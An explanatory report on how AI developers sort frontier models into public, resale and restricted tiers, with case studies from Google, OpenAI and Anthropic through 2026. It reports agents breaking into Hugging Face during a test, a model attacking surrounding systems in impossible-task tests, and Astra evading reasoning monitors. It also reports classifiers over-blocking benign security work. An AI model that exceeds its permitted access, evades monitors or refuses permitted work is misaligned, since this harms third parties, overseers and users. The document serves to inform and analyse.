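# Access tiers for frontier AI models: public release, enterprise resale and restricted specialist models

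## What are the access tiers, and where did they come from?

AI developers sort their models into access tiers according to who may use them. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can be open to anyone with an account. It can also be available through a cloud company or inside another firm's product, or only to institutions that the developer has vetted. Developers have sorted language models in similar ways since 2019, when the main worry was machine-written fake news. By 2026 the main worry was software security, and one company could use every tier in a single day's announcements.

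On 21 July 2026, Google announced products at three levels of access in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. It released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, to software developers, businesses and everyone with the Gemini app. It offered CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for security flaws in code and drafts repairs, to its cloud customers, who would run it on models already on general release. It restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model with extra training in security work, to governments and trusted partners.

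Google's tiers were less settled than its announcements suggested. CodeMender opened only in preview, a trial stage before full commercial release (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026). Flash Cyber was due to reach its pilot partners "soon". Google's larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still in testing with partners, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that the quick pace of Flash releases had not extended to the Pro line. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) covered the day's announcements mainly as news about price, which fits 3.6 Flash but does not explain why Google held Flash Cyber back.

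### Models, safeguards and software flaws

A model is a trained system, stored as a very large file of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A variant is a version of a model that the developer has trained further or configured differently. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes one such variant, Flash Cyber, as Gemini 3.5 Flash with fine-tuning, which means additional training on a narrower set of tasks.

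Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer's computers send back the answer, and the customer never holds the model's weights. Cloud platforms, such as Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, rent computing and now models to businesses. Models are usually priced by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gemini 3.6 Flash launched at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

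Safeguards are the training and external filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Google released 3.6 Flash with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said it had also trained the model to refuse as few beneficial requests as possible.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of such a flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. Finding a vulnerability is the starting point for both, so vulnerability research is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. In tests on Google's own systems, Flash Cyber found a flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. Popa and Flynn justify the restriction by arguing that it gives defenders a head start in finding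 and fixing flaws before anyone can exploit them, and gives fewer people the chance to misuse the model.

### The three tiers

In the simplest case of enterprise resale, one company sells another's model. Google Cloud, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's commercial terms govern their use, and Google Cloud enforces those terms with its own abuse-monitoring systems. Google both develops and sells CodeMender, but customers still buy it from Google Cloud and sign Google Cloud's contract. The same model can also be sold under different contracts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers direct users of the Gemini API to one set of terms and cloud customers to another. Businesses often want zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*,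 they have to take specific steps to get it, because Google may otherwise log prompts to look for abuse.

CodeMender's price changed during 2026. In July, Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reported that Google would charge by the token once the preview ended. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* later listed the same introductory rates for CodeMender as for the newer Flash models it could run on.

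The restricted tier changed more. On 2 September a standing scheme, the Fairwind Program, replaced the July pilot. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 participating organisations. Members received a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that this model shares a core with its public counterpart, but goes only to trusted defenders because its safeguards against cyber misuse are more permissive. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members may not share or resell their access.

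| | Public tier | Enterprise resale | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | CodeMender running generally available models, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026; 3.8 Flash Cyber, September 2026 |
| Who can use it | Anyone with the Gemini app; developers and businesses through the API | Any Google Cloud customer (Flynn) | Governments and organisations that Google has approved |
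| What they can ask | General requests, subject to safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks | Scanning, testing and repair of code | Dual-use security tasks for defence or academic research (Google DeepMind) |
| Who monitors use | Google | Google's cloud business, which may log prompts (Google Cloud) | Google, together with the member organisation, which must track its employees' use |
| What it costs | $1.50 in and $7.50 out per million tokens at launch (Google) | With 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, $0.75 in and $3.75 out per million tokens until 31 December 2026, then double (Google Cloud) | The July launch posts gave no price |

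The enterprise resale and restricted tiers can differ only slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* lists the models that ordinary cloud customers could choose for CodeMender in July. The default was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from which Google had made the restricted model, Flash Cyber. A bank outside the pilot could therefore run the same agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but without Flash Cyber's security fine-tuning.

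Product labels such as "preview" and "general availability" describe how finished a product is, so customers have to check for an allowlist to find out whether they can use it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber" as generally available from 23 November, although only customers on the Fairwind allowlist, a register of approved users, can call it. CodeMender was still in preview in July, but any cloud customer could try it.

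Google repeated the July split twice in November. It released Gemini 4 Carbon and its cyber version together on 10 November, then Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and its cyber version five days later. Some models also move from restricted to wider access. On 17 November Google dropped the allowlist for AlphaGenome, its model for analysing DNA, so that any cloud project could deploy it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists 19 November 2026 as the model's retirement date from the enterprise platform, just under four months after launch.

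### Downloadable weights and internal models

In all three tiers, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A developer can go further and publish the weights for anyone to download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes downloadable systems from fully open ones, whose developers also publish components such as the training data. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, which limits how open a free download is in practice. The developer also cannot undo the release. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the developer of a downloaded model cannot directly watch what people do with it, and that users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

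A developer can try to share a model's weights only with approved people, but copies can spread to others. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

The models at the other end never leave the company. Solaiman calls these fully closed, and notes that outsiders may not even know they exist. Only the developer can study them, and the public may see only a few flattering samples. Restricted models tend to pass through this stage first. Google's engineers, for example, were already running Flash Cyber on the code of Chrome, Android and YouTube when the company announced that partners would get it soon.

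### Staged release: GPT-2, 2019

Solaiman's timeline of language models shows that openness was the norm until GPT-2. OpenAI announced that model in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company feared that people would use GPT-2 to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In May, OpenAI described two mechanisms. Staged release meant publishing successively larger versions, so that people could study each one before the next arrived. Partnership-based sharing meant giving the largest versions early to groups in AI and security that were preparing for the consequences. The public received a version with 345 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights, and a rough measure of size), while partners received versions with 762 million and 1.5 billion. The whole sequence took nine months.

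OpenAI did not expect the delay to last indefinitely. It acknowledged that some other researchers could already reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the implications. Seven years later, Google made much the same argument for Flash Cyber, except that the extra time was for patching.

Model size has not lasted as a proxy for danger. Shevlane objected that OpenAI's smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, so withholding the large one was a crude way to limit risk. The model Google restricted in July 2026 was small and cheap, and it came from an older generation than the model released to the public that day. Google said only that access would expand over time, and did not commit to an eventual public release, which is how the staged release of GPT-2 ended.

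### The API: GPT-3, 2020

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Revenue would help pay for research. The models were so large that hardly anyone outside big companies could have run them. And a company can adjust access to an API if people find harmful uses, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. Commercial and safety motives both favored an API, as they often still do, so it would be naive to treat either as a cover for the other.

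OpenAI first offered access through a private beta that people had to apply to join. It reviewed each customer's app before launch, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how open-ended. It considered tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially prone to misuse, and considered tools safer if they had a fixed topic, a length limit or a person checking the output. After 17 months, OpenAI removed the waiting list and said better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). The most advanced language model on sale was then open to the public, though OpenAI had not released its weights.

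OpenAI later wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that people often misused its models through the API in ways other than those it had feared most. Although this is a company's account of its own product, it supports the case for an API in one respect, because a developer that has released its model's weights is much less likely to learn that it feared the wrong kinds of misuse.

Frontier models are now ordinarily sold through an API, and safeguards serve much of the purpose that the waiting list once did. The preference for narrow applications has been less consistent. In July 2026, Google's partners were to reach Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, which limited them to finding and fixing flaws. By November, approved customers could send requests directly to the cyber versions of Gemini 4 through the API.

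### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane called the GPT-3 arrangement "structured access", meaning a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting round the controls by modifying or copying the system. Developers can publish some facts and withhold others, but Shevlane argues that it is harder to publish know-how for its good uses alone. People learn either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't run it without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Structured access avoids this problem because the developer keeps the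 model file and controls how people use the model, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building and can be cancelled.

Developers can build controls on use into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. Shevlane also suggested tiered access for different types of user. Google's cyber models work much like this, combining looser safeguards in the software with stricter vetting of customers.

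A year later, Solaiman proposed a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (a website or chat window), API access, downloadable and fully open. Moving towards the open end makes outside research and auditing easier and misuse harder to control. Solaiman placed each system at the level where its developer first released it, which fits 2026 badly because one family of models can now occupy several levels at once. The same paper makes a distinction that fits better, between public access and gated access, which is open only to selected people. Developers can choose either for hosted, API and downloadable systems. Google's July products all ran on hosted computers, so they sat close together on the scale, but Flash Cyber differed from the others because access to it was gated.

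Early proposals for controlling access gave outside bodies a larger role than Google does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after publishing unflattering results. Shevlane imagined a shared repository, a "GitHub for structured access", where an outside body would set the terms for many developers' models. Shevlane took seriously the complaint that structured access centralises power in AI companies, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. On this view, publishing the weights would not solve the problem either, because users would be free to use the model but nobody would have a say in how others used it. Google has no neutral board to decide who joins Fairwind. An organisation that wants to join contacts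 its Google Cloud account team, and Google reviews the application.

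## How do developers decide which tier a model belongs in?

Developers say they measure what a model could do if misused, compare the result with a threshold they wrote in advance, judge whether their safeguards are strong enough, and then choose who gets the model. In practice, the written thresholds have less effect on the choice than this suggests. A rating determines how strong a company's safeguards must be, but the company itself judges whether they are strong enough. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model that its main safety policy would have allowed it to release, while OpenAI gave a model its highest risk rating and began releasing it two days later.

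Companies publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety policies or frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, lists twelve developers that have one.

### From test results to an audience

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to find out the most that a determined attacker could get from a model. They use a version that almost never refuses, run it at its highest settings and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. Testers start with automated tests. If these leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts at misuse by experts.

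OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It weighs the test scores alongside other evidence and can depart from them. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how it could contribute to severe harm. By this OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or seriously injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The report also covers the safeguards against each of these risks and how well they work. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

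OpenAI counts a restricted audience as a safeguard, so the choice of audience enters the decision earlier than the sequence implies. A company can argue that malicious users will fail because the model refuses their requests and resists jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round its safeguards), or that monitoring will catch them in time. It can also argue that the people with access won't misuse the model, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access". A developer that doubts its filters can therefore still release a model to a smaller group if it can make a convincing case that those people won't misuse it.

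Competitors can also affect the decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own safeguards. It must first announce the change and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

### The thresholds for cyber and biological risk

The table gives OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025, which the company applied to its 2026 models. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The Google row describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

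| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber: High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
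| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
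| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Filters on requests, with exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the weights |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
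| Google, cyber and weapons of mass destruction | Give attackers enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Release only after a governance body accepts a written case that the risk is low enough |

None of these thresholds determines a model's tier. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026 and has still sold them to the public with safeguards. A High rating would keep a model in the restricted tier only if OpenAI could not make the safeguards work for everyone or chose to remove them.

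Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold. The company assesses cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement for frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, acknowledges that it can be hard to set thresholds for cyber risks and to tell which safeguards are sufficient.

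Anthropic's policy is also less binding than it was. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

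### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after the company had spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. It had never taken this step before. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The members include Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and roughly 40 more organisations were to get access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

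No written threshold required this decision. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic found overall that catastrophic risks remained low. It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

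A critic could read the footnote as an admission that the policy missed the most important danger. A defender could answer that the policy is meant for catastrophes, and that Anthropic was right to deal with a lesser danger by other means. The defender describes the policy fairly, but this leaves outsiders with little to rely on, because nobody could have predicted the decision from the policy's thresholds, and the thresholds would not require Anthropic to make the same decision again.

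Anthropic's account of when it could end the restriction also changed quickly. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Within a week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and described its safeguards as robust enough. It seems more likely that Anthropic lowered its demand for precision than that the technology changed that much in a week. On 2 June it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were deliberately broad and passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which Anthropic said it had accepted in order to release sooner.

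### GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026

On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model built on its general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved users. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI rated both models High for cybersecurity, but below Critical. The public could use Sol, so the rating does not explain why OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The models differed mainly in which requests they would accept. OpenAI gave them requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login system or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. Sol completed 1.5%, and only 2.0% when OpenAI removed its external filters for approved defenders. The cyber model was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol scored higher on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed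 Sol's higher score to the cyber model's shorter reports.

Under its framework, OpenAI had to justify releasing each model on different grounds. For Sol, it could point to refusals and filters. It had trained many of the refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it relied on identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings from users. OpenAI acknowledged that a model with reduced safeguards carries more risk, both from misuse and from the model's own behaviour.

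The line between High and Critical is not entirely clear, because the Critical threshold depends on whether a model can attack "many" well-defended systems "without human intervention", and reasonable experts could disagree about either phrase. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber fell short of Critical, although its researchers had used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 flaws in the core of an operating system.

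### Astra, August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still dealing with this security failure when it tested its next model, Astra, which had not been involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

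By 3 September OpenAI was releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, without having lowered its rating. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. The safeguards had changed in those weeks, and OpenAI now judged them sufficient.

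OpenAI had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better, and it refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. External filters had to catch the rest. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible tasks, as its agents had done in July. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI added automatic monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The internal version of this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

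OpenAI also gave different users different levels of access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to approved defenders later. A separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November.

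These are substantial changes, but the evidence that they were enough comes mainly from OpenAI, and some of it suggests they were not. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, which OpenAI monitored as one of the safeguards it had added to justify the release. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days later, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable in other settings.

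OpenAI also departed from its framework as an ordinary reader would understand it. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August, when Astra may have reached Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that it wrote the new requirements as it went. That is a defensible way to handle a surprise, but a written threshold is meant to settle such questions beforehand.

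### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that stronger safeguards would be enough for the next models. Axios reported on 24 November that many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

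The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave and outsiders can still try to steal it. The model may also have more opportunity to do damage there, since staff connect it to the systems they use to build the next model.

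OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for models in internal use. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra-based models and requires the models to pass alignment tests and a period of limited use before making them widely available to staff as coding agents. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or runaway AI research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. Dangerous cyber skills alone would not require this analysis, so keeping a model internal could leave outside defenders unaware of what they may soon face while the developer keeps using the model for its own research.

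### Capacity, price, copying and publicity

A company may limit access to a model because it is short of computing capacity, wants to charge more, fears that rivals will copy the model, or likes the attention. It can have these motives and also be concerned about safety, but each motive would leave somewhat different evidence.

Capacity clearly shaped the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. It made the model fully available from the first day to API customers and to businesses that paid by usage. Subscribers who paid a fixed fee would have it at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic planned to restore it to subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Anyone willing to pay for each use could have the same model with the same safeguards, so the limit depended on how people paid. A safety restriction would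 depend on who the users were or what they asked, and adding capacity would not lift it.

A capacity motive is harder to rule out for Mythos Preview. Its price was more than twice Fable 5's, which is consistent with a model that was expensive to run, and limiting the programme to about 50 initial partners would have greatly reduced demand. The June launch is better evidence of Anthropic's motives. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Since the model and the price were the same, running costs and a wish to charge more can't easily explain why Anthropic restricted only one version. Knowing whether Anthropic added partners when it got new hardware or when they passed its security checks would help explain the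 April decision on Mythos Preview.

Commercial pressure can also lead a company to release a model more widely. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) presented the Astra launch as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the initiative, and reported the company's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. A company in that position loses sales with every week of delay. That loss makes the August pause more credible as a safety measure, but it is also a reason to scrutinise the finding, less than four weeks later, that the safeguards were ready.

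Fear of copying is harder to separate from safety, because Anthropic treats copying as a safety problem too. It argues that rivals could train their own models on Claude's answers and release them without safeguards. Google and Microsoft were among the first companies to get Mythos Preview, which suggests that copying was not the main reason to withhold it, since Anthropic would then be expected to exclude other AI developers first. Their inclusion does not rule out the motive, because a contract is easier to enforce against a few known companies than against thousands of API customers. Fable 5 is stronger evidence that copying was not the main concern, because Anthropic sold it to the public and blocked only its cyber skills. This exposed nearly all of the model's general abilities to copying, with only a filter for suspicious requests to protect them.

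A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Nolan reports that shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% in March after Fortune revealed that Mythos existed. Anthropic had accidentally made public a draft blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The company therefore held this view before the April announcement, but it wrote the draft for publication, so the draft is weak evidence of its motive. If publicity were the whole explanation, the claims would be hard to check and the company would lose little by restricting the model. Some of the claims can be checked. Google, for example, confirmed and fixed a serious Chrome flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is harder to verify how much OpenAI gave up, because outsiders have only its word for how long it paused training and how much work it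 stopped. Records that a company did not write for the public would be better evidence. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version exaggerated the danger.

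## How does one model become both a public and a restricted product?

Developers have used three techniques. Anthropic offers one model with two sets of safeguards, as the public Claude Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos. OpenAI trained a variant of its public model to refuse fewer security requests and handle some of them better. Google gave a small general-purpose model further training in security. The technique also affects what ordinary customers get. A Fable user gets the model's full abilities except on requests that involve risky subjects, while a user of Google's public model never gets the extra security skill.

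### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, confirms that the public and restricted models have the same weights. The safeguards on Mythos can differ by user. Security partners received the model with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

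Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so any refusal that Anthropic trains into Fable is also in Mythos. Without external safeguards or added instructions, version 5.1 of the shared model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests in a test covering 16 areas, such as illegal drugs and violence. But Anthropic can't train the public model to refuse security work without also hampering approved defenders, so most of the separation has to come from outside the model. The main tool is the classifier, a separate AI system that flags risky requests or answers.

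In Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards work in two stages. While the model processes a request, a probe (a simple detector) checks its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs that the exchange concerns cybersecurity. If the probe flags the exchange, a language model trained as a classifier reads it. The two results together determine whether Fable's answer is blocked. If it is, on most interfaces Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and a notice tells the user about the switch.

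To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It also added attacks generated by its own automated testers and gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal from Fable. But for a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI models, it first intended to alter the request and steer the model without telling the user. Customers could not have told whether a poor answer reflected the limits of Fable's abilities or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose, and researchers measuring those abilities would have gotten misleading results. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the launch on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Anthropic fixed this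 within 48 hours, after a strong backlash. Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

### Which requests the classifiers block

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers use, after a dispute with the US government had taken Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5, July 2026 |
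|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
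| Benign use | Writing secure code; installing patches; responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testers do much the same things as criminals. Their legitimacy depends on who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed to the work, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from a conversation. The public version therefore blocks this whole category of work, and Anthropic has to check customers' identities and purposes before it can offer these skills to anyone.

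Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous ones do. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only content that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June, after the launch, it trained a new classifier that stopped one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

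Security specialists noticed as soon as Fable 5 came out that its safeguards blocked harmless requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who complained that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's own categories class secure coding as benign, so the classifier was blocking work that Anthropic wanted to allow. The alternative was to launch later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* discusses a similarly broad classifier and estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

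### How many fallbacks are harmless?

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all of those sessions were probably harmless, because malicious users are rare. Suppose that 50,000 of a million sessions (5%) involve a fallback, and that 100 of the million are malicious and the classifiers catch them all. The other 49,900 fallbacks, or 99.8%, are then in harmless sessions. If the classifiers miss some of the malicious sessions, the harmless share is even higher.

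The figure of 100 is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. With 1,000 malicious sessions, at least 98% of fallbacks would still be harmless. Malicious sessions could account for half of the fallbacks only if they made up at least 2.5% of all use. A quite accurate filter for a rare event can still stop mostly innocent people, which is a good reason to give the people it stops a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

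The average also doesn't show how much the fallback rate varies between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a security engineer could see several in a morning. The 5% covers all of Fable's classifiers, including the one for biology and chemistry, so a security team can't use it to estimate how often the cyber safeguards will interrupt its work.

A fallback in a harmless session is also not always a classifier error. An engineer testing a client's network with permission is doing nothing wrong, but Anthropic meant to block that request in the public version. Anthropic can reduce such fallbacks only by changing its rules or moving the engineer to the restricted tier, not by making the classifier more accurate.

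### What changed in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new model's cyber safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them.

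The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is different from fewer interventions. When Anthropic decides to allow a kind of request that it used to block on purpose, interventions fall even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. The classifier also seems to have improved. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding sessions than Fable 5, although it still blocked more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable public model. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable because of its stronger cyber skills.

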